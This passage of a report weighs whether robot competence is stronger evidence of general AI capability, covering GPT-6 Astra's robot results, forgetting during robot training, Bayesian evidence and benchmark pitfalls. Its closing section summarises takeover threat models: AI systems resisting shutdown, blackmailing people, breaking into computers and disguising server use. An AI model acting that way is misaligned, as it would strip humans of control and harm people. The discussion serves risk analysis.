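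Both models used the same interface, so it can't explain the gap alone, though it could suit one model better than the other. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.4 was fairly poor at controlling a pinball-like machine directly, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy to control the machine. GPT-5.5's 0.88% measures how well it chooses hand positions from images, and it might have done much better by writing programs.

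All of these explanations could be partly true. The cleanest way to separate them would be to give copies of one model extra training, one on computer use, one on spatial puzzles and one on robot recordings, and test each copy on RoboDojo's five groups. Astra shows that a general-purpose model can control a robot, but until someone runs that experiment, it will remain unclear how much of its training contributed to that ability.

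### Speed and cost

Astra is also very slow. RoboDojo's official limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Cai and colleagues report that Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes. With ten times the steps, an average trial took more than three hours. On the obstacle course, Galbot had to pause the simulator 250 times for about 40 seconds each, which adds up to almost three hours of computation for 30 seconds of movement.

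Pausing a simulator while the model thinks removes one of the main sources of mess in physical environments. Legg and Hutter's measure would not count the delay, but a pan on a stove keeps heating in the meantime, as Cai and colleagues confirmed in a prototype home that keeps running while the model thinks. Astra's results in paused simulators are therefore better evidence that it can work out what to do than that it could handle a real kitchen.

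Trained policies can supply the speed, but supervising them also takes time. In Galbot's RoboDojo trials, π0.5 produced most of the movement, but adding it reduced the text Astra had to process by only 45%, because Astra still had to review each proposal.

Slowness is a bigger problem than cost. Cai and colleagues estimate the cost at about a dollar per million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. At that price, a trial on one set of simple household tasks costs about a dollar and takes nearly an hour, and a trial on a longer set costs about nine dollars and takes nearly two hours. Few people would pay that much for household chores. But Berman and colleagues point out that an arm fixed to a bench doesn't have to balance, so slow decisions matter less. They consider laboratory automation and light manufacturing plausible uses already. A model could be useful in such places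 long before it is fast enough for a household, provided that someone had made the workspace orderly enough that the robot didn't need to react quickly.

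## Whether robot training improves other abilities

GPT-6 Astra, a model trained mostly on text and images, became moderately good at controlling robot arms. If physical competence were the deeper kind of general capability, learning to control a robot should improve a model's language, reasoning or planning at least as much as training on text and images improves its robot control.

To test whether robot training improves other abilities, researchers can record a vision-language model's scores on questions about pictures, science or mathematics, train it on robot actions, and then ask the same questions again. Higher scores would suggest that physical skill supports other abilities. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on a new task, whatever it is. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because the same weights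 store many abilities, and training adjusts them for the new task without protecting the old abilities.

### PaLM-E

Google ran an early version of this test with PaLM-E, which combined the company's language model PaLM with an image-processing network. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained three sizes of the model on a mixture of images, text and robot data. The model wrote instructions such as "pick up the sponge", and separate policies moved the robot's joints to carry them out.

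The team compared each model with the version of PaLM it came from on 21 language tests:

| Size of PaLM-E | Writing answers: before and after | Change | Understanding: before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| 562 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.8% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

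The understanding tests are mostly multiple choice, so a model can earn points by guessing, and the percentages understate how much ability was lost. On Winogrande, where guessing gives about 50%, the smallest model fell from 68.3% to 55.3%. The largest model kept nearly all of its earlier ability, perhaps because a bigger network can learn something new with smaller changes to what it has already learned. Its gain of 0.3 points in understanding is too small to be evidence that robot data helped.

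Robot data probably didn't cause most of the loss either. It made up only 8.9% of the mixture, and nearly all the rest was pictures with captions or questions. Plain Wikipedia text made up 0.5%.

Driess and colleagues also found strong transfer into robot planning. In one simulated environment, the model had to plan how to grasp or stack blocks after seeing only 320 examples of each task. When it was trained on the full mixture instead of data from that environment alone, its success rate rose from 30.6% to 74.1% for grasping and from 32.9% to 74.6% for stacking. But the mixture added both web data and data from two other robots, so the result doesn't show how much the robot tasks helped one another. With an image encoder that represented each object separately in three dimensions, the model did better without the web-scale data, scoring 82.5% and 76.2%. Much of the original difficulty may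 therefore have been in seeing the blocks rather than in planning.

### How much later models forget

Most VLAs are far smaller than the largest PaLM-E, and many train only on movements. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it is built on. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Physical Intelligence's models with their backbone, PaliGemma. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL on robot data themselves.

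| Original model → robot model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic → OpenVLA | College-level questions with pictures (MMMU) | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Prismatic → OpenVLA | Reading text in pictures (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 |
| PaliGemma → π0-FAST | General questions about pictures (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| PaliGemma → π0.5 | General questions about pictures (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL → robot model | Whether an object is in a picture (POPE) | 88.87 | 0.04 |

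A score of 0.04% on POPE is too low to be due to ignorance alone, and suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so even a model that had forgotten everything about pictures would be right about half the time if it still answered "yes" or "no". *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained only on actions could no longer produce valid text.

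But models also lose knowledge during robot training. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) tested OpenVLA on several categories of visual knowledge. The model's performance fell most for traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, but stayed level for colours. If the model had only lost the ability to write answers, it should have done equally badly in every category. The paper's explanation is that robots use colour to identify the right object, so robot training keeps that knowledge in use, while robot datasets contain few traffic signs.

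Aissi and colleagues tested PaliGemma and π0.5 on questions about scenes in which robots work. PaliGemma got 21.7% of the spatial questions right and π0.5 got none right, although π0.5 completed between 88% and 96% of the simulated manipulation tasks. This is their most relevant result for the evidence claim, because a policy can evidently use spatial information to move an arm without being able to use it to answer a question.

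### Preventing the loss

One remedy is to mix ordinary questions about pictures and text into the robot training. In *From Pixels to Actions*, this kept scores within 1.5 points of the original on five tests of understanding. But π0.5, which Physical Intelligence also trained on a mix, scored only 8.2 on VQAv2. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mix of robot and general data failed to stop the decline. The results probably depend heavily on the choice of general data and the details of training.

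Another approach shields the backbone from the action expert, the network that produces the movements. The expert starts with random weights, and during training its errors produce gradients (signals for how to adjust each weight) that normally flow back into the backbone too. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this can damage the backbone's knowledge and slow training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks those gradients. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting actions as symbols in its own output.

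*TwinBrainVLA* keeps a frozen second copy of the backbone that the trainable copy draws information from. With Qwen2.5-VL as the backbone, this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. A single larger backbone averaged 44.8%, so the gain wasn't simply due to having more weights.

Hancock and colleagues write the robot's actions as ordinary language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". They then train the model with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original ones unchanged. Their model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about pictures. This was mostly due to LoRA, because a version that used arbitrary symbols for actions kept about as much. But describing actions in words did help the robot apply what it knew. Asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent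 from the robot data, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with actions in words and 30% with arbitrary symbols.

A model can also recover abilities it lost during robot training. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of π0.5, divided the result into many components, and learned how much of each to keep. The merged model scored 48.7 on VQAv2, close to PaliGemma's 53.8, and did about as well as π0.5 on the robot tasks. One set of weights can therefore both answer questions about images and control a robot, so learning to control a robot does not require forgetting.

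These remedies mostly return a model to roughly its original performance. Hancock and colleagues' model improved on three of 12 tests, including a chart-reading test, where its score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. But its score fell from 50.6 to 43.3 on RealWorldQA, which consists of questions about photographs of everyday surroundings. If the model had learned something general about the physical world from robot training, that score should have been among the first to improve.

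### Gains from simulated homes and games

Some kinds of embodied or interactive training have improved other abilities. Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, had agents plan chores and wander at random in a simulated home, then turned what happened into text. After training on this text, the language model GPT-J improved from 30.4% to 67.0% at counting objects in a described scene, and its score for tracking an object from room to room rose from 33.9 to 98.7. GPT-J also did better on seven of eight tests from an existing set of short reasoning puzzles, but fell from 40.5% to 26.1% on the eighth. It became very slightly worse at predicting text in general.

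Many of these tests closely resembled the training, but some learning transferred between skills. A smaller model scored 22.7% on counting before any of this training, 28.9% after it, and 35.1% when Xiang and colleagues left out the counting exercises. Practice at following objects around a house apparently taught it something about counting them. However, both models only read about a physical environment, without seeing images or moving anything, so the result supports training on text about physical events more than having a body.

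Training on video games has improved abilities further from the training task. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach simple games to a model that takes in images and text. The model improved at mathematics problems with diagrams and at questions from many academic subjects, without losing general visual ability. Training on two games helped more than training on either alone. *Game-RL* (2025) trained models on questions about game scenes and also found consistent gains on general tests of visual reasoning.

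Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 had the opposite result. It is a version of Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports how its scores changed relative to the original Gemini, first after it learned from recordings of people playing and then after further reinforcement learning:

| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
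|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The paper calls these reductions modest, but a quarter of a mathematics score is a large loss. Learning to move around simulated worlds did not help on the science test, which includes physics. But that test is not a good measure of physical intuition, because graduate-level physics has little to do with judging whether a stack of boxes will fall. Questions about everyday mechanics would be fairer.

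Both kinds of training involved games, so the results probably differ because of what the models practised. SIMA 2 learned largely by copying people's key presses. The studies that found gains rewarded models for correct answers or successful play, which encourages step-by-step reasoning that is also useful in mathematics. The studies also started from different models, and Gemini, on which SIMA 2 is based, may have had more ability to lose. To test whether the games matter, researchers could give a third model the same amount of reinforcement learning on non-spatial puzzles, such as logic problems.

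Robot-oriented training that stays close to language also seems to do little harm to other abilities. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) trained a model both to describe a movement as a path of points through space and to answer general questions about images. On public tests, it matched or slightly exceeded the original model. But the general questions alone might have produced the small gains, and the same is true of the mixed training in *From Pixels to Actions*. To isolate the effect of the robot data, researchers would need to train another model on the same general questions without that data.

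### The two directions compared

There is much stronger evidence that language and vision training helps robots. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connected backbones of different sizes to the same kind of action network and trained only that network, using the same demonstrations each time. The backbones were frozen, so they could not lose what they had already learned. With 10 demonstrations per task, a policy with a 552-billion-weight backbone succeeded in 87.8% of trials, while one with a 2-billion-weight backbone reached 85.6% with 50 demonstrations per task. When the objects or surroundings changed, the largest backbone's policy succeeded 45.1% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 31.3%. It also plugged in a real charger in nine of ten trials, compared with four of ten for the smaller one.

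Size alone doesn't explain these results. In the tests with changed surroundings, one 32-billion-weight backbone did worse than a 2-billion-weight model from the same family. Still, the largest backbone had learned something from images and text that made robot skills easier to acquire. In a more specific example, *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports that training a model on multi-step spatial questions improved its scores on five other spatial tests and made it a better backbone for a robot policy.

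Transfer from robot data to other abilities looks weak or negative by comparison, partly because of how researchers run the tests. They usually train a model on language first and movement second, so language is the ability it risks forgetting. A robot policy later trained only on text would probably get worse at folding towels. Several remedies prevent most of the damage while keeping the robot skill, so the large losses are better evidence about the training method than about physical competence.

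The lack of clear gains may instead be due to robot datasets, which are tiny and repetitive compared with the text and images on the web. A few thousand recordings of an arm moving blocks are unlikely to improve a model that has already read millions of descriptions of objects. More varied robot data might do better, as it did for new household tasks in the π0.7 experiment.

Some of the asymmetry is probably real, however. People write about nearly everything they do, including cooking, carpentry and how to hold a screwdriver, so text contains a lot of information about physical work. A record of joint positions contains almost nothing about law or history. More robot data could not change this, although it might still improve more closely related abilities such as spatial reasoning, planning or physical intuition. Present evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that physical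 competence is the deeper kind of generality.

### An experiment with matched data

Separating these explanations would require training models from scratch on matched amounts of robot and text data. One model would get only text, another only robot data, and a third both, mixed together from the start so that neither comes last. All three would then take the same text and physical tests. The comparisons are:

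Benefit of robot data = text-test score with both − text-test score with text only

Benefit of text = physical-test score with both − physical-test score with robot data only

Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, so it would help to convert each benefit into an amount of data, such as how much extra text would have improved reasoning as much as the robot data did. Researchers should also repeat the experiment at several scales. If scarcity explains the asymmetry, the benefit of robot data should grow toward that of text as both datasets grow. If the benefit of robot data stays near zero while text continues to help the robot, the asymmetry is real.

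Matching the amounts of data is difficult because an hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, and most of the video data is repetitive. Researchers could match the datasets first by hours of human experience and then, separately, by the computation used in training. Enough physical data may soon exist if datasets like Figure's Index keep growing, though Index records human behaviour rather than robot commands. The text tests should include everyday mechanics, spatial puzzles and planning. Factual recall should be scored separately, because recordings of tasks like towel folding don't teach a model facts such as the capital of Peru.

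## How much each result should change the estimate

Nobody has run an experiment with matched data yet, so anyone judging a robot's success has to work with rough probabilities. Writing them down still shows which guesses the conclusion depends on.

### Two robots and two language models

Let the hypothesis be that a system is general, meaning that it would also succeed in domains far from its training. Suppose an observer starts by giving this a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

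new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Imagine a robot that makes beds in new homes after training on a large amount of household data. A general system might manage this with probability 0.6. A narrow one might manage it with probability 0.5, because its makers prepared it for exactly this job. The ratio is 1.2, so the new estimate is

1.2 / (1.2 + 9) ≈ 12%

Now imagine that a model with no robot training makes the same beds with the same robot. Even a general system could easily fail at this, so give it a probability of 0.3. A narrow system would almost never succeed, so give it 0.01. The ratio is 30, and the new estimate is

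30 / (30 + 9) ≈ 77%

The same arithmetic works for language models, again with invented numbers:

| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trained on household data makes beds in new homes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Model with no robot training makes the same beds | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% |
| Language model passes an exam like many in its training text | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11% |
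| Language model solves a newly written problem in a field it has barely seen | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% |

The ratios differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but only slightly between the two robot results, which involve a body, and the two language results.

AI models may have seen the questions in many benchmarks during training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked ten benchmarks for signs that models from different years score differently even when their overall capability is the same, which can happen when test questions leak into training data. It found such signs in six of the nine benchmarks it could test. A more direct check is to compare models from before and after a benchmark's release, but seven of the ten benchmarks had no earlier models to compare.

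*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* includes an example of how distance from training affects performance. In a simulated test called LIBERO-Long++, a robot does several chores in a set order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in the original order but never when the order changed, although the individual skills were the same. GPT-6 Astra, which had studied demonstrations of the separate skills, succeeded 98% of the time in the original order and 97% when it changed. Success in the original order is therefore weak evidence of generality, since a policy that always fails when the order changes can still usually achieve it.

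Success in the new order is much weaker evidence of general capability when we compare against a better narrow system, so the choice of comparison can matter as much as the result. LiLo-VLA, which links separate policies for individual objects, succeeded 85% of the time in that order. Even if a general system were certain to succeed, the likelihood ratio against a narrow system like that would be at most 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

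### How far the conclusion survives

The starting probability of 10% is arbitrary, so here are the two robot cases with other starting points:

| Starting estimate | After the trained robot's success | After the untrained model's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 97% |

The untrained model's success is the stronger evidence whatever the starting estimate. That would change only if a narrow system with no robot training could make the beds at least a quarter of the time, since 0.3/0.25 is also 1.2.

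The figure of 77% is much more fragile because it depends on the guess that a narrow system would succeed 1% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio drops to 6 and the estimate to 40%. At 10%, the estimate is only 25%. An observer can call the system "probably general" only if they are confident that a narrow one would succeed less than about 3% of the time, and few people have good grounds for such a precise belief.

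The observer might also be wrong about the training. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the supposedly untrained model had in fact seen a lot of household robot data, in which case the trained robot's probabilities apply. Then

P(success, if narrow) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035

P(success, if general) = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.315

The ratio falls from 30 to about 9, and the estimate falls from 77% to 50%. If the chance of hidden robot data is 20%, the estimate is 27%.

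This uncertainty applies to Astra, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, neither lists robot recordings nor rules them out. It lists over a billion images, over a million hours of video, unnamed private datasets, and synthetic data for domains where examples are scarce. OpenAI marked the form's row for data other than text, images, audio and video as not applicable. That makes a large store of robot joint readings less likely, but developers can also write robot movements as text. Built In, a technology news site, says that OpenAI is reportedly hiring specialists in humanoid robots, so the company may have had a use for such data.

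### Errors that inflate a result

These calculations also assume that the observer knows how the success came about, but observers usually know only what the developer reported. A narrow system may be far more likely to lead to an impressive report than to do the job reliably.

Selected videos are the simplest case. Suppose a developer films 100 independent attempts and publishes one success. A narrow system that succeeds 1% of the time will provide at least one success with probability

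1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A general system is almost certain to produce at least one success, so the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 1.6 and the estimate from 77% to 15%. A success reported without the number of attempts is a warning sign. Cai and colleagues list 14 successes in 14 runs in their tests with one pair of real robot arms, but they describe these as demonstrations and state that every run they reported succeeded. The runs show what Astra can do with the arms, but not how often it succeeds.

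Extra retries have a similar effect within one trial. With ten independent tries, the narrow system's chance rises to about 10% and the general system's to 97%, which gives a ratio of 10 and an estimate of 53%. It therefore matters whether the system had a longer limit than its competitors. Retrying can still involve skill if the system notices what went wrong and changes its approach. Researchers could test for this by hiding the outcomes of earlier tries from the system. If it did just as well without them, its extra successes would have come from luck.

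A person may also be operating the robot, which is hard to tell from a video. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without a disclosure, viewers judged correctly whether a person was controlling the robot 52.4% of the time. They were right about 64.7% of the videos with an operator and 44.6% of those without one. If everyone who was wrong gave the opposite answer, a viewer's suspicion that there is an operator has a likelihood ratio of only 0.647/0.554, or about 1.2. Labels on the videos raised overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

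A written log of every human intervention would be more useful than footage. It should include advice as well as remote control. In one of Cai and colleagues' trials, for example, a robot hand grasped a bottle only after a person gave Astra feedback in the last ten minutes.

A model tested with "no fine-tuning" may still have studied demonstrations. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, Astra succeeded in 70.8% of trials without demonstrations and 90.8% after studying some. Its weights were the same both times, so either score could be described as "no fine-tuning". Readers should check which files and examples the model had during the test.

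A controller sometimes handles the hard part of a task. On 100 simulated household activities, Astra's success rate rose from 1% to 37% when it could specify positions for the robot's hands instead of joint angles, even though the controller supplied only the geometry. Giving the same controller to a weaker model is a good way to check how much the controller contributes. GPT-5.5 almost always failed with the interface that Astra used on RoboDojo, so the interface doesn't account for most of Astra's success there. The same check would help interpret a result in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, where Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks using pretrained whole-body controllers.

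An average can make very different systems look alike. On Bench2Dex, a test with 26 tasks for robot hands, Astra scored 25.6% under the standard step limit and π0.5 scored 25.5%. But Astra loaded balls into a box in all three attempts, while π0.5 did so 8% of the time. Astra never loaded citrus fruit onto a plate, which π0.5 did 64% of the time. Three attempts are too few to measure Astra's skill at any single task, but the two profiles clearly differ. Publishing results for each task would make such differences visible.

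The last error is to count related successes as independent. If success in each new home had its own likelihood ratio of 1.2, thirty homes would give a combined ratio of 1.2³⁰, or about 237, and raise the estimate from 10% to 96%. That is far too high, because a narrow robot that can make beds in one new home can probably make them in the next. In the extreme case, where a robot can make beds either in every home or in none, success in thirty homes provides no more evidence than success in one.

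Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more tests of the same kind may not help. A model's success on a set of legal questions is equally consistent with it being good at legal reasoning and with it recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. More questions written in the same way would not distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of task, such as a request that involves finding the current law.

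Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on the state earlier jobs left behind, so analysts should normally count runs instead of jobs. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the sample size is the number of objects, so 100 lifts of the same unfamiliar mug count as a test on one object.

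### Failures that reveal little about understanding

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failure caused by slow responses or poor hardware as a lack of understanding.

Suppose that with a good robot body, a general system would make a bed 60% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time. A failure then has a ratio of 0.4/0.99 and lowers the estimate from 10% to about 4%. If both systems instead had grippers that could hardly hold a sheet, and their success rates fell to 5% and 0.1%, the ratio for a failure would be 0.95/0.999, and the estimate would fall only from 10% to 9.6%.

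Cai and colleagues' real robots had many problems of this kind. Astra was asked to find a washing machine and press a button, and it did so in both trials, but no wash started. The researchers blame the machine, which needed a second press soon after the first and showed a fault code in one trial. In a trial with a humanoid, all 26 of Astra's arm movements either stopped short of their targets or timed out. Astra still picked up a toy and dropped it back on the table, but the same hardware problem might have caused a failure on a slightly harder task.

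A good way to find the cause of a failure is to have a person do the task with the same cameras, grippers and delay. If the person also fails, the equipment is probably the cause. If the person succeeds easily, the model's failure is more informative about its ability. Researchers can also pause the task while the model computes, or fit better grippers, and see whether the failure disappears.

### The prototype benchmark

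Cai and colleagues designed a prototype benchmark that removes several kinds of help. Its tasks are based on what people need rather than what robots can already do, it provides no demonstrations, and its clock keeps running while the model thinks. They built a simulated one-bedroom flat in which pans heat food, taps fill sinks and doors swing, and had Astra control a wheeled robot there using only the robot's own cameras.

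A typical request is "Could you make me breakfast?", from a resident who leaves in 15 minutes. In the researchers' illustrative scoring, toast is worth 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1. The value stays the same for 15 minutes, then falls steadily to zero at 30 minutes. If the two parts are multiplied, egg and toast after 21 minutes earns

0.8 × (30 − 21)/15 = 0.48

which is slightly less than plain toast on time. The robot also has duties that nobody mentions, such as closing the fridge within a minute and turning off an empty burner within two.

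Astra had serious trouble. While putting away shopping, it left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes. When it held the fridge open to get bacon, the door blocked its other arm, and when it let go, the door swung shut. It kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned.

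The failures with the tap and the fridge door suggest that Astra had trouble working out how unfamiliar things move, while the burned egg was mainly a problem of speed. The running clock makes the benchmark a better test of whether a robot would be useful in a home, but not necessarily a better test of generality, because a slow general system would also fail. Running every task with and without the clock would separate failures caused by slowness from those caused by a lack of generality.

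The flat is still a proof of concept, and Cai and colleagues describe only a few episodes. Scoring would also be difficult. In research they cite, models judging robot success from images reached at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

### Matched tasks with and without a body

The prototype can't show what a body adds, because all its tasks need one. A test of the evidence claim would pair each physical task with a software task that is messy in the same ways:

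| | With a body | Without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Make breakfast before the resident leaves | Get a shop's website taking orders again before a sale starts |
| Unfamiliar equipment | A toaster and an air fryer with no manual | Payment and stock software with no manual |
| Changes by itself | Food keeps cooking | Orders and complaints keep arriving |
| Unstated duty | Close the fridge | Close any temporary accounts |
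| Irreversible mistake | Burning the last egg | Emailing every customer by accident |

People should try both tasks in each pair beforehand so that the researchers can match the tasks for how long they take and how often people fail. It would also help to test a version in which the model instructs a person who does exactly what it asks. If the model makes a good breakfast this way but not with the robot, its weakness is in controlling the robot, not in planning.

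An outside group should write the tasks after the model's training cutoff. OpenAI gives Astra's cutoff as 6 August 2026, so tasks written after that date can't have been in its training data, although similar ones could. The group should publish every attempt and run a specialised household robot on the same physical tasks for comparison.

Researchers would then test the same systems in domains far from both halves of each pair, such as diagnosing a faulty boiler, drafting a lease and teaching a child fractions. This would let them estimate the likelihood ratios instead of guessing them. Suppose they test 40 systems, of which 10 do well in the distant domains and 30 don't:

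| Test | Passed, of the 10 that do well elsewhere | Passed, of the 30 that don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Matched software tasks | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In this invented example, success with a body is the stronger evidence, but other numbers could just as easily favour software. The distant domains need to include both physical and non-physical work, or the choice of domains will determine which kind of success looks like stronger evidence. The 40 systems also shouldn't be versions of the same few models, because Reynolds's warning about shared data and model lineage applies here.

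Smaller differences between success rates take more trials to detect. According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten trials of a task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and 100 trials leave about 10. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

A test of generality needs far fewer tasks if general and narrow systems should perform very differently on them. If a general system completes each of ten unrelated tasks with probability 0.3 and a narrow one with probability 0.01, the general system will complete at least two of them 85% of the time and the narrow one 0.4% of the time. Completing at least two is therefore about 200 times as likely for a general system, which is enough to raise the estimated probability that a system is general from 10% to 96%. Success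 in thirty bedrooms seemed to be similarly strong evidence only because the calculation wrongly treated the bedrooms as independent, so the ten tasks must have as little in common as possible.

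## Which kind of generality matters for alignment risk

Alignment risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. It excludes harm from people who deliberately misuse AI and from machines that malfunction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls unintended behaviour misaligned only if it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A robot that hid a knife so that nobody could interrupt its cooking would be misaligned, while one that dropped the knife because its gripper slipped would have malfunctioned.

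Even if success in homes and streets were the best evidence of generality, people worried about alignment should watch robots most closely only if robots demonstrate the kind of generality that makes unintended aims dangerous.

### The abilities the main arguments require

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that seek power. Money, computers and influence over people help with almost any aim, so a capable system with a slightly wrong aim could have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them back. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

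His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained power over people. It could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

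None of these requires a body. Carlsmith says that even a system that can only answer questions could count as an agentic planner. He thinks self-driving cars plan but probably lack strategic awareness, because they combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions about traffic. A driverless taxi can cope with a very messy environment without modeling what it could do with more computing power.

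A system can also have advanced capability without being equally good at all tasks. A model could beat every expert at hacking, persuasion and research but fail at many tasks that people find easy, such as folding a towel. Hernández-Orallo's measure would give it a low generality score if difficulty were based on human effort, yet it could still have all three of Carlsmith's properties. A high score wouldn't be alarming in itself, since a weak assistant that does only very easy tasks can have perfect generality. This risk depends more on whether a system is strong at the tasks that give power and understands the world broadly enough to combine them.

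Carlsmith admits that strategic awareness comes in degrees and that concepts like agency could be misleading. He also gives reasons why an automated economy might not use many systems of this kind. Factory work, for example, favours specialised machines, which may have little need for plans or a broad model of the world.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes two ways a system can acquire its abilities. In the task-based approach, developers train AI for each job separately, while in the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills and then does new jobs with little or no training for them. Running a company is hard to automate with the task-based approach because each attempt takes years and no two companies face the same circumstances. A system that ran a company well would probably have learned most of the necessary skills from other tasks.

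This distinction applies equally to systems with and without bodies. Figure's household policies, each fine-tuned for one chore, are fairly close to the task-based kind. GPT-6 Astra's control of robot arms looks generalisation-based, unless its training included a lot of robot data.

Generality that comes from generalisation is harder to make safe. Developers can watch a bed-making robot make hundreds of beds, but they can't test a system on jobs they haven't thought of. If its skills carry over to an unforeseen job but the intended aims don't, it will competently pursue the wrong goal. Success at a robotics task should therefore raise more concern about alignment if the system wasn't trained for it, but so should success at an equally unfamiliar software task.

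### What AI companies track

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, along with reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. Anthropic's set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research. None of the three had a separate category for robotics.

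These lists fit Carlsmith's argument fairly well, since they concentrate on abilities that give power. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also assesses what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This would cover actions taken through a robot but doesn't require one. The report leaves out milder kinds of misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

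Leaving robotics off the list is reasonable as long as models act mainly through computers. But physical skill could make a listed ability more dangerous. A model that knows a lot of biology poses a different risk if it can also run laboratory equipment, and testing only its knowledge would not reveal the difference. So even without a robotics category, companies have a reason to test models with the equipment those models will be able to use.

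### Acting through people, money and computers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky answers the common objection that an AI system without a body can't be very dangerous, because it can't touch anything and people can unplug it. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and considers whether they could succeed if they tried.

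Karnofsky imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, without assuming superhuman intelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates for a system built around 2036, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could make money from research and financial trading, recruit or blackmail people, break into computers, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

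Unplugging the AI systems might not be easy. Human allies could rent servers for them, so that the property would officially belong to people. Or the systems could make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work.

Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to the claim that AI must have a body from the start to be dangerous. But it depends on a very large number of copies sharing an aim and coordinating without people noticing in time. In his scenario, the systems later set up factories and build robots and weapons, so bodies still matter to how the conflict ends.

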